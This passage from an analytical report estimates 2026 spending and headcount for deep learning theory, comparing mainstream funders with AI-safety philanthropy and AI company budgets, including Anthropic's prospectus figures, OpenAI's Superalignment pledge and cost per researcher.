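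The Alignment Project's rules probably encouraged some relabelling. Applicants had six weeks from the launch to the first deadline, and UK AISI preferred projects to begin about two weeks after signing. It recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if UK AISI paid for them directly. Those terms suited researchers who already had a team and a suitable idea. UK AISI also invited people to reuse unsuccessful proposals from two of its other schemes. But it allowed extra time for hiring, and its researchers spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans.

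NSF guarded more directly against relabelling in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. It required a separate safety plan and refused proposals that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate. A similar rule would exclude much of deep learning theory, because a better understanding of how networks learn often has no immediate safety application.

Energy Conserving Descent is hard to classify as either mainstream or safety-motivated work. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed the algorithm before the Alignment Project grant, which pays to test it at a larger scale and to find out whether it can steer training toward aligned solutions. Those experiments are new safety research. The cost of inventing the algorithm should be counted as spending by whoever funded it at the time, even if Silverstein now describes the whole line of work as alignment.

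## Company spending and computing power

AI companies also pay people to study how networks learn, and their budgets are far larger than any grant programme's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than $100 million a day, compared with a high estimate of $74 million for a whole year of unlabelled mainstream theory funding worldwide. If even a tiny share of a budget like Anthropic's goes to such research, it could exceed all the funding counted so far, but the actual share is hard to find out.

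### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public for the first time. The costs for the first half of the year appear in Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*:

| First half of 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.95B |
| Personnel | $3.15B |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17B |
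| Everything else | About $1.7B |
| **Operating expenses** | **About $17.0B** |

This breakdown groups spending by what the money bought, so it doesn't give a total for research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the computing bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Research computing therefore cost at least $4.5 billion, and more than $6 billion if it includes everything that didn't serve customers. Adding between half and all of the personnel bill gives an estimated total of roughly $6 billion to $9 billion for research and development in six months.

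Franzen's breakdown has no separate line for safety, alignment or interpretability. That is weak evidence that spending on them is low, because a company selling shares has little reason to draw attention to costs that bring in no revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety.

Anthropic added third-quarter results in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came from short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. About half of the quarter's bill therefore bought less computing than it would have under a long contract.

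The quarter also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. That is more than one estimate of all AI safety philanthropy in 2026 ($1.8 billion), but it isn't research spending by Anthropic. Any of it that reaches safety charities belongs in the philanthropic total for the year they receive it.

The largest figure is the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend, nearly all of it on computing. Rijo says this covers about two decades, which would average $45 billion a year, close to the current rate. But the payments are far from even. Franzen mentions one equipment lease that costs about $125 billion over five years.

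### An estimate from staff and computing

Anthropic has not published a figure for its spending on deep learning science, so the only way to estimate it is to multiply the number of staff by the cost per person and add the cost of computing. All three inputs are uncertain.

Author lists give a rough idea of staff numbers. Anthropic's 2025 interpretability paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has more than two dozen authors. Some may have worked on it part-time, and the company has grown since, so the estimate is based on an assumed 30 to 150 people who study how networks learn and represent information as part of safety work.

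Anthropic's personnel bill for six months was $3.15 billion. If it employed 4,000 to 6,000 people, the average cost per person would be $1.05 million to $1.6 million a year, including shares. Researchers probably cost more than average, so the high case uses $2 million per researcher.

The computing bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. Between half and two-thirds of that would be for research and development. Deep learning science probably gets a very small share, because training and testing new models uses so much of the computing power. The range of 0.2 to 2 percent given below is a judgement.

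| Anthropic, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 70 | 150 |
| Cost per person | $1.0M | $1.4M | $2.0M |
| Staff cost | $30M | $98M | $300M |
| All research computing | $14.5B | $17B | $19.3B |
| Share for deep learning science | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Computing cost | $29M | $102M | $386M |
| **Total** | **$60M** | **$200M** | **$690M** |

The estimate depends most on the share of computing that goes to theory. Changing that share by one percentage point moves the middle estimate by $170 million, several times the high estimate of what philanthropists spent on the subject in 2026. A published figure for the share would improve the comparison more than correcting the grant records would.

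Under the wide definition, which includes all technical safety work, estimated company spending is about $0.3 billion to $2.2 billion, assuming 150 to 600 people and 1 to 5 percent of research computing. The high figure would mean that nearly a fifth of personnel spending goes to safety, which seems unlikely.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 accounts were leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the figures as reported, not filed. OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These totals don't separate spending on research from spending on serving customers, or safety research from other research.

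Evidence about staff is limited. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's count, it uses a narrow definition of safety, and it is more than two years old.

Google DeepMind's spending is even harder to estimate because it is part of Alphabet. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 gives $49.3 billion of research and development spending for the whole group, including work on self-driving cars and phones. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their safety team grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. That made the team 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023, but its budget can't be estimated from growth rates without a starting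 size.

The estimate of total spending across the three companies assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend a quarter of Anthropic's figure in the low case, half in the middle case and the same amount in the high case. The totals are $90 million, $400 million and $2.1 billion. The range is so wide that the middle figure indicates little more than the right order of magnitude.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

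People sometimes estimate company safety spending from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. The company set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

"To date" matters a great deal here. The promise covered a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023, and You finds that the company's spending on computing has grown about threefold each year. After three years of such growth, the total is 27 times as large, so a fifth of the original amount is 0.7 percent of the new one. Chips have also become cheaper for a given amount of work, which would shrink the share further. (If "secured" included contracts for future delivery, the share would be somewhat larger.)

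OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even this promise. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled for computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other groups.

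The 20 percent pledge is not a sound basis for estimating safety spending in 2026. There is no evidence of $3.4 billion in safety research, which is what 20 percent of the roughly $17 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 would come to.

### How much of this is safety spending?

Company spending is harder to classify as mainstream or safety-motivated than grants are, because a foundation usually states its reason for making a grant. Suppose a company spends $10 million finding out why its model invents legal citations. The researchers trace the problem to a stage of training, and their method also helps detect a model that deliberately deceives its users. The work is useful to both customers and safety researchers, so the $10 million could be counted in either category.

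One could count the full $10 million, because safety researchers will use the method regardless of who paid for it or why. A funder who wants to know what has already been studied should include it. Anthropic could also point to its stated public benefit, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

But a purpose that broad would make Anthropic's entire computing bill safety-motivated, including the cost of training models for sale. The company must also balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. And classifying research by corporate charter would count the same experiment as safety-motivated at Anthropic but not at Google, which makes little sense. Some of this research may also increase the risk. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as having AI improve AI,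 and a better understanding of training would presumably speed that up.

One argument for counting none of it is that the company would have spent the money anyway. A company loses customers if its models invent citations, so the $10 million is a cost of making a good product. Outsiders may not benefit either, since the company can keep the results to itself. A philanthropist who subtracts this spending from the amount the field needs would be relying on research that the company might never publish and could cut after a bad quarter.

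I think counting none of the company spending goes too far, at least for work with no obvious customer. A company can sell a coding assistant this year without knowing whether a model could hide harmful goals throughout training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published some of their interpretability research, which academics build on.

The remaining option is to count part of the spending, and the sensible part to count is whatever exceeds what the company would have spent if it cared only about its products. If the product team would have spent $6 million to fix the citations, the other $4 million is safety-motivated. But nobody outside the company can observe the $6 million, and people inside it have a reason to understate it. Counting half of the middle estimate gives $200 million across the three companies, but the one-half share is a placeholder. The combined estimate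 should therefore show company money separately, with totals that include none, half and all of it.

Companies also employ theorists whose work has no particular connection to safety. At Microsoft Research, Greg Yang studied how networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide. Normally, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) changes as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again, which is expensive. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) rescaled the starting weights and learning rates layer by layer so that the best setting stays roughly the same at every width. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning cost 7 percent as much as training the large model.

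This work is deep learning theory, but its funding is neither safety-motivated nor mainstream, so it needs its own row for company research. Scaling laws belong in that row too. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, found that when data and computing power are plentiful, a model's loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16 percent. A company can use the formula to decide how large a model to train. Safety researchers would like to use it to predict dangerous abilities, but a lower loss doesn't show which abilities will appear.

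### Computing power per researcher

Comparing spending in dollars hides part of the gap between universities and companies, because they pay very different amounts for mathematicians and chips. Experiments are better measured in GPU-hours. Here, a GPU-hour is one hour on an H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, so one H100 running all year supplies 8,760 of them. The conversions here assume $2.50 per GPU-hour, though Anthropic also uses other companies' chips and probably pays less on its long contracts.

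Academics are generally unhappy with their computing power. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with it at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and people who want more chips are probably more likely to respond. Access also varies a lot between universities. Princeton bought 300 H100s for its language-model researchers in 2023 and the University of Texas at Austin built a cluster of 600, while a typical group elsewhere might share a few.

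The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American government's attempt to even this out. A federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, to give researchers computing power, data and training. By coincidence, You gives $433 million as Anthropic's computing bill for 2023, an amount the company now spends in about four days. NSF began a much smaller pilot in January 2024, with donations including $24 million of computing from Nvidia over two years and $20 million of credits from Microsoft. Researchers in every field can apply, so theorists compete with people who study proteins and weather.

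The UK AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project's computing credits allow experiments beyond what academics can usually run, but it doesn't state the amount. Every £50,000 of credits would buy about 27,000 GPU-hours if a team spent them on nothing else.

Resolution plans to buy chips for small and medium experiments and rules out large training runs. Under the earlier hiring assumptions, and with $5.4 million set aside for regrants, the base portion of its $160 million grant leaves about $6 million a year for computing. Spending all of the conditional money on computing as well would raise this to about $24 million a year. For the table, half of the computing money is assumed to pay for AI models and half for chips shared by 50 people.

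| Researchers | Basis | GPU-hours per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary university group | 1–8 GPUs each, in use half the time | 4,400–35,000 |
| Princeton's cluster | 300 GPUs, 100–300 users | 9,000–26,000 |
| NAIRR pilot | Nvidia's donation, 200–1,000 users | 5,000–24,000 |
| Resolution | $3M–$12M of chips a year, 50 people | 25,000–94,000 |
| Anthropic, deep learning science | Low and high estimates above | 390,000–1,000,000 |

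By these rough estimates, a researcher at Anthropic has perhaps 4 to 40 times as much computing power as one at Resolution, who has about as much as a well-equipped academic or several times more. The numbers of users are assumptions, and an hour on many academics' machines does less because their chips are older. The NAIRR row is too low because it leaves out the government's own supercomputers. Anthropic's row depends on the guessed share of 0.2 to 2 percent, so it isn't independent evidence for that guess.

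### Which questions need large models

Whether the gap matters depends on the question. Training a model takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. The cost then grows with the square of the model's size, because a model ten times as large also needs ten times as much text. An H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which gives:

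| Parameters | GPU-hours for one run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 | $3.50 |
| 1 billion | 83 | $210 |
| 10 billion | 8,300 | $21,000 |
| 100 billion | 830,000 | $2.1M |

The grokking experiments by Muckatira and colleagues used models in the smallest class. With 17,500 GPU-hours a year, an academic could train thousands of models of that size, about 210 with a billion parameters, or only two with 10 billion. Two runs at 10 billion would show very little, because researchers usually need to vary the data, the model size and the random starting point to find out what causes an effect.

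Better engineering reduces the computing power needed at the lower end. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out that an academic could reproduce Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four GPUs in 18 days (1,728 GPU-hours). The original training took three days on 64 GPUs (4,608 GPU-hours). Both figures are well above the one in the table because the model was trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

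Many questions don't require training a model. The Pythia release includes 154 saved versions from the training of each of its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. A researcher can download these to measure how the learning coefficient changes during training, and pay only for the measurements. Interpretability research on finished models with public weights also avoids the cost of training them.

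Proofs about idealized networks need no GPUs, but they now have computing costs. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, so a mathematician with a large budget for them can try many more proofs than one without. GPU-hours don't measure this spending well, because the researcher pays a company for answers and doesn't run the chips. For pure theory, a few hundred thousand dollars of model access may soon be more useful than a GPU cluster.

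Questions about scale itself are hard to study without large models. If an ability appears only above a certain size, small runs will not show it, and an experiment on whether a model hides its goals needs a model capable of hiding them. Theory can sometimes replace the large run, as Yang's did for learning rates, but someone had to train the 6.7-billion-parameter model to confirm that the settings carried over. A theorist with a similar prediction about deception would need a partner with a frontier model to test it. Companies also rarely publish the data and rewards they use in the later stages of training, so an academic with a million free GPU-hours might still be unable to repeat the training that gave a commercial model its behaviour.

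## Counting the researchers

Salaries and computing budgets differ so much between universities, nonprofits and companies that a dollar total is a poor guide to how many people work on a problem, so a headcount may be more useful. Two counts of the AI safety field already exist, but mainstream theorists are harder to count because most are professors and students who also do other things.

### The 2025 census of AI safety

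*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The non-technical group isn't relevant to this comparison, since the organizations in it, such as the European AI Office, don't study how networks learn.

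The technical figure is the sum of guesses for about 70 organisations and leaves out three that had closed. For each one, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made an "intuitive guess". The first version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then with 40. The corrected version lists it once, with 30, and has a total of 604.

Readers mostly thought the total was too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the census, and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, compared with 10. The method also favours organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics who do relevant work under another name, many Chinese groups, and company staff who work on safety part-time.

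Anthropic's entry looks especially low. McAleese counts 40 people there, all under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, and interpretability is one of them. A total of 40 people would mean about three per team.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true total for 2025 was probably 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated, or about 900 to 1,200. However, part of the increase came from a change of method. In the 2022 model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while in the 2025 model each has its present staff in every year since its founding. The 2025 model therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which is surely wrong.

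The same assumption makes growth look too slow. McAleese's fitted curve rises by 21 percent a year, but going from 300 people to 604 in three years requires growth of 26 percent a year. Some of that increase comes from a longer list of organisations, so the true rate could be above or below 26 percent.

In spring 2026, people who follow hiring in the field were still asking for a newer count. If growth continued at 21 to 26 percent, the census figure would reach about 770 to 810 by December 2026 and would still have the same gaps.

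### How many of them study how networks learn?

McAleese puts each organisation in a single category. The ten interpretability organisations have 122 people, a fifth of the technical total, but much interpretability research examines finished models without studying how training produced them. The closest matches to deep learning science are Timaeus, with eight people, and Simplex, with two. ARC adds four if heuristic arguments count as deep learning science.

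Arb Research's survey counts researchers by topic instead of by organisation. It estimates 10 to 50 full-time equivalents for *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. Five of the 12 papers and posts listed under that topic have an author from Timaeus's leadership. Several others come from university groups, which may well have mainstream grants.

These ranges are rough, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each topic, and they overlap. The survey gives 100 to 200 people for reverse engineering (working out which parts of a network perform a computation) and 50 to 100 for sparse coding (splitting a network's internal activity into separate concepts), and lists Leo Gao of OpenAI under both. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour at the companies that train them, and adding that topic alone would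 nearly double McAleese's total.

Resolution absorbed Timaeus and hired from UK AISI, so adding its staff to the 2025 census to get a count for late 2026 would count those people twice. The estimate below excludes AI companies, although perhaps 30 to 150 people do related work at Anthropic alone.

| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 8 | 30 |
| Simplex and ARC | 2 | 8 |
| University researchers on safety grants | 5 | 20 |
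| **Full-time equivalents** | **15** | **58** |

The low figure for Resolution assumes that only Timaeus's original eight work on the subject. The high figure assumes a staff of 50, with 60 percent working on deep learning science, the highest share in the earlier estimate of its budget. Fifty is the top of the range in Simplify's *Resolution*, a job-site profile that deserves little weight because it also lists the new organisation as shrinking by 11 percent. The university row is a judgement based on the size of the known grants, and a middle figure of 30 people seems reasonable.

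### Mainstream theorists

The Simons Foundation lists 17 members of its Physics of Learning collaboration, a director and 16 principal investigators. Five of them work outside the United States, in Canada, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan, so adding up national counts could count the same person twice. The collaboration receives at most $2 million a year, or about $118,000 per member. That might pay for one postdoc each, but not the members' own salaries as well.

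Seventeen is obviously a small part of the field. The grant estimates from earlier sections give a rough way to extend the count, on the assumption that each grant has one lead researcher:

| Source | Lead researchers |
|---|---|
| NSF ordinary grants, at $117,000 a year each | 70–180 |
| Other American programmes, including Physics of Learning | 50–120 |
| Europe | 30–90 |
| Canada | 30–60 |
| China | 200–800 |
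| **Total before removing overlaps** | **380–1,250** |

If the average leader holds 1.3 of these grants, there are about 290 to 960 different leaders. The total leaves out Israel, Japan and several other countries, as well as theorists without a current grant.

Students and postdocs do much of the research, and nearly everyone also does other work. The next step therefore requires assumptions about the size of each group and the share of the year its members spend on deep learning theory.

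| Mainstream theory, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead researchers | 290 | 530 | 960 |
| Share of a leader's year | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Students and postdocs per leader | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of a student's or postdoc's year | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| **Full-time equivalents** | **230** | **900** | **2,700** |

Nearly 60 percent of the middle figure comes from China, where the number of theory grants was the weakest guess in the mainstream estimate. For a reader who rejects that guess, the middle figure would be closer to 370.

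### Testing the count against conference papers

Conference papers could provide a separate test. The main venues are three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a smaller one for learning theory, COLT. An analyst would search three years of abstracts with the same kinds of terms that find theory in NSF's award records, read a sample to remove false matches, and count everyone with at least two theory papers. The two-paper minimum excludes people who helped with one project and moved on. The analyst would also have to remove authors at companies and safety organisations, and distinguish between people who share a name.

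Suppose, with invented figures, that the conferences published 36,000 papers in three years and 3 percent were mainly about deep learning theory. With four authors each, those 1,080 papers would have 4,320 author places. If people with more than one paper filled half of those places and averaged 3.5 papers each, there would be about 620 such people. The other 2,160 places would belong to 2,160 people with one paper each.

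These 2,780 authors amount to far fewer than 2,780 full-time equivalents. A professor might have spent three weeks on a paper that took a student eight months, yet each counts as one author. If repeat authors spent half their time on theory and the others spent four months each over the three years, the total would be about 310 plus 240, or 550 full-time equivalents. If real papers gave a similar result, it would suggest that 900 is too high, though 550 would still be within the range.

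Counting authors would also skew the comparison between the two sides. Safety researchers publish some of their work as blog posts, so Arb Research read every post on the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, as well as papers. A search of conference proceedings would miss those posts and any theorist who spent three years on one hard proof.

Self-description is an even weaker measure. McAleese found 45 people with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers choose these tags themselves and can easily add one, so part of the increase may be existing researchers relabelling their work.

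### The faculty time that universities pay for

American universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and NSF normally allows its grants to add no more than two months' salary. Grant totals therefore leave out most of the time professors spend on research.

In the middle case above, 530 leaders each spend 30 percent of the year on deep learning theory. If grants pay for an average of one month of that time, universities pay for the other 22 percent of the year, or about 115 full-time equivalents in total. At an average salary of $150,000, which allows for lower salaries outside the United States, that is about $17 million a year. The low and high cases, with salaries of $100,000 and $200,000, give about $3 million and $61 million.

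The middle figure is almost as large as the $18 million estimated for all philanthropic spending on deep learning science in 2026. It should not all be counted as mainstream funding, because universities also pay most of the salary of professors, such as Tom Goldstein at Maryland, whose grants come from safety funders. Some professors have both kinds of grant, and universities don't pay salaries to serve either motive in particular. It is better to report faculty time separately, as with company spending, than to include it in either total.

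Universities would employ these professors anyway, so the money isn't a response to AI risk. But anyone deciding whether a problem is neglected still needs to know how many experts already think about it.

### What one researcher costs

Resolution's $108 million base, spread over 60 people for three years, comes to $0.6 million per person per year, including computing. The 60 people and the three years are assumptions made earlier, and Resolution won't have all 60 from the first day.

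If Resolution grows from 20 people to 60 over two years, as assumed earlier, it gets 140 person-years out of three years, at $0.77 million each. Growing to only 40 people, the low end of its target, would raise the cost per person-year to $1.08 million, and growing to 80, the high end, would lower it to $0.6 million. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, a job listing, describes Resolution as growing to more than 60 staff in six months. If it grew that fast from the start, a person-year would cost about $0.64 million. But an AI system wrote that description, and Resolution may not hire as quickly as planned.

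Advertised salaries make these figures believable. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists Resolution's pay for in-office engineers as $236,000 at the most junior level, $451,000 in the middle and $930,000 at the most senior. Operations staff get $198,000. If two-thirds of the staff earned the middle engineering salary and the rest earned the operations salary, the average would be about $367,000. Benefits and office costs of 30 percent would raise it to $477,000, not counting computing. Anthropic has advertised a role that calls for some familiarity with safety research at $315,000 to $340,000, plus shares in the company, which Resolution doesn't try to match.

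University researchers cost much less. If an American doctoral student costs $50,000 a year in stipend and benefits and $25,000 in tuition, adding 49 percent overhead on everything except tuition brings the total to about $100,000. A postdoc with a salary of $70,000 and 30 percent benefits costs about $136,000 a year with the same overhead.

| Researcher | Cost per person-year | Computing included? |
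|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | $0.10M | No |
| Postdoc | $0.14M | No |
| Resolution, 60 people throughout | $0.60M | Yes |
| Resolution, growing from 20 to 60 | $0.77M | Yes |
| Anthropic, middle estimate | $2.9M | Yes |

At the rates assumed earlier for an ordinary university group, computing power would add $11,000 to $88,000 per person. Even so, one person-year at Resolution costs as much as four to seven student-years.

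Students are not necessarily a better use of money, because they need supervision. In late 2025, MATS Research found from 23 interviews that AI safety organisations lacked senior people to provide it. Many had money to hire but took only people who could already work alone. Resolution also has no current plans to recruit researchers who need substantial mentoring. Universities supply the supervision at little extra cost to the funder, and they train the people Resolution will want to hire later. But a student who starts in 2026 will probably finish around 2031, which may be too late to help, since Resolution thinks superintelligence could arrive in the next few years.

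### When money and headcount disagree

These differences in cost are large enough to reverse a comparison. Labelled mainstream programmes spent about $4.8 million in 2026, while Resolution's middle case for deep learning science is $15 million a year, which makes its effort about three times as large when measured in money.

The mainstream programmes could pay for about 41 people at $118,000 each, the average of what a student and a postdoc cost. If each professor supervises two of them and spends 30 percent of the year on the work, faculty time adds the equivalent of another six people. Resolution's $15 million pays for about 19 people at $0.77 million each. The mainstream programmes are more than twice as large by headcount.

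Excluding companies, the middle estimates for the whole field are 900 mainstream theorists and 30 safety-funded researchers, a ratio of 30 to 1. The ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 180, so the only safe conclusion is that mainstream theorists far outnumber safety-funded researchers.

Funding and headcount can also grow at different rates. Coefficient Giving expects its yearly safety commitments to roughly triple from 2025 to 2026, while the number of people in the census would grow by about a quarter. Commitments per person would therefore rise from about $0.6 million to $1.3 million. Part of that increase is misleading, because the larger grants cover several years and the census includes people paid by companies and governments. But the shortage of senior researchers is a good reason to expect money to grow faster than staff.

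Automation will probably widen the gap, because Resolution's spending on AI models adds to its budget but not to its headcount. The people MATS Research interviewed expected organisations to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. If they are right, a future census could count fewer researchers even if the field is producing more research than ever.

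## The combined estimate and what it implies for the next safety grant

Mainstream funders spent about $50 million on deep learning theory in 2026 and safety philanthropies about $18 million, if the middle estimates are right. The ratio is 2.8, though anything from 0.5 to 13 would fit the evidence. Whether another safety grant is worthwhile also depends on how much of the mainstream research is useful for safety.

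### The totals by boundary

All figures are for the calendar year 2026, in millions of dollars, with middle estimates in brackets.

| Boundary | Mainstream | Safety philanthropy | Shared grants | Mainstream ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.6–5.8 (4.8) | 1–2 (1.5) | None | 0.3–6 (3.2) |
| Middle | 25–80 (50) | 6–46 (18) | 0.8–13 (3.6) | 0.5–13 (2.8) |
| Wide | 636 from NSF alone | 1,000–1,800 | 8–32 | Not meaningful |

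The mainstream total within the middle boundary combines the labelled NSF and Simons programmes with theory funded through ordinary grants, institutes, defence agencies and foreign science agencies. Only the labelled programmes are well documented. The $50 million figure is roughly the midpoint of the range and has no other basis.

The wide boundary doesn't give a usable ratio. NSF's $636 million is its spending on all AI in fiscal year 2024 and leaves out every other agency. The safety figure ranges from what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 to a rough total for all AI safety funders, and both ends include multi-year grants.

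The shared grants come mostly from the Alignment Project. Up to $0.3 million of the shared money is Open Philanthropy's part of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and NSF's part is already in the mainstream total. Counting the shared money as mainstream raises the middle ratio to 3.0, and counting it as safety money lowers it to 2.3.

The table excludes two large sums that don't fit the definitions. AI companies spent between $90 million and $2.1 billion on deep learning science, with a middle estimate of $400 million, and universities paid for about $17 million of professors' time.

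### What moves the ratio

The baseline for the tests below counts a full year of Resolution's grant, which puts safety philanthropy at about $24 million a year and the ratio at 2.1. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Change | Safety money per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24M | 2.1 |
| Resolution's grant lasts two years, not three | $32M | 1.6 |
| Resolution's grant lasts four years | $21M | 2.4 |
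| A sixth of Resolution's budget goes to deep learning science, not a third | $17M | 3.0 |
| 60 percent of Resolution's budget goes to deep learning science | $36M | 1.4 |
| Mainstream funding is $25M | $24M | 1.0 |
| Mainstream funding is $80M | $24M | 3.3 |
| Half of company spending counts as safety money | $224M | 0.2 |
| All company spending counts as safety money | $424M | 0.1 |

How Resolution divides its budget affects the ratio more than how long the grant lasts. If Resolution receives all the conditional money, spends everything in two years and devotes 60 percent to deep learning science, the ratio falls to 0.9. If it receives only the base grant, spends it over four years and devotes a sixth to deep learning science, the ratio is 3.6. Which side spends more could therefore depend on a single organisation's plans.

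Even so, company spending matters far more. Counting half of the middle estimate cuts the ratio to about a tenth of its starting value. Counting only half of the lowest company estimate, which is $90 million, still gives a ratio of just 0.7. On these estimates, mainstream funding exceeds safety funding only if company spending is excluded.

Overhead has a smaller effect. If overhead is 49 percent on mainstream grants and 10 percent on safety grants, the ratio of mainstream to safety money that reaches the research is 1.5 instead of 2.1.

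### From 2020 to 2026

The labelled programmes have hardly grown, from $4 million a year when MoDL began in 2020 to about $4.8 million in 2026, before inflation.

The rest of the comparison with 2020 relies on guesses. Total mainstream spending may have been between half and all of its 2026 level, or $25 million to $50 million. Timaeus did not exist yet, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate for the whole AI safety field in 2017 was only $9 million. If safety philanthropies spent $0.2 million to $1 million on deep learning science in 2020, mainstream spending was 25 to 250 times as large.

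Those numbers could easily be wrong, but it is hard to dispute that the ratio has fallen. For it to have been as low as 3 in 2020, even with mainstream spending at $25 million, safety philanthropies would have had to put more than $8 million into deep learning science, which is nearly the whole 2017 estimate for AI safety. Most of the fall since 2020 comes from growth in safety funding, and most of that growth comes from one grant in July 2026.

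### What neglectedness measures

Funders who care about AI risk often choose between problems with a formula from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

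The factors are called scale, solvability and neglectedness. Their product is the good done per dollar, because the middle terms cancel. Neglectedness is larger in smaller fields, since an extra $200,000 increases a $20 million field by 1 percent and a $200 million field by 0.1 percent.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference. A problem that receives $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that receives $100 million scores 6. On this scale, deep learning science scores 7.2 if only safety philanthropy counts, 6.3 if all mainstream theory counts too, and 5.1 if half of company spending is added. The drop from 7.2 to 5.1 makes the problem look eleven times less neglected, but it comes only from counting more of the existing spending.

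The 80,000 Hours framework usually counts only direct effort, from people deliberately working on the problem, and lowers the solvability score if much useful work happens indirectly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few researchers try to prevent ageing as such, but most of the progress probably comes from the much larger field of biomedical research. Doubling the small direct effort would then achieve less than the neglectedness score suggests. Mainstream deep learning theory could contribute to alignment indirectly in the same way.

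80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that someone with a motive could exploit this. The warning applies here because "deep learning theory for alignment" is a very narrow problem.

Others doubt that the formula deserves its influence. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that it gives neglectedness too much weight. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, accepts that returns diminish but points out that the return curves differ in scale and shape between problems. If so, $20 million might nearly saturate one field but be barely a start in another.

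### Why returns might be logarithmic

Estimating the value of the next dollar from past spending requires an assumption about how value grows with spending. The usual assumption is that it grows logarithmically, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives a theoretical argument for this. He considers a field with many separate problems, some of which take a week and others decades. He assumes that about as many cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each new batch costs ten times as much as the last but is worth about the same.

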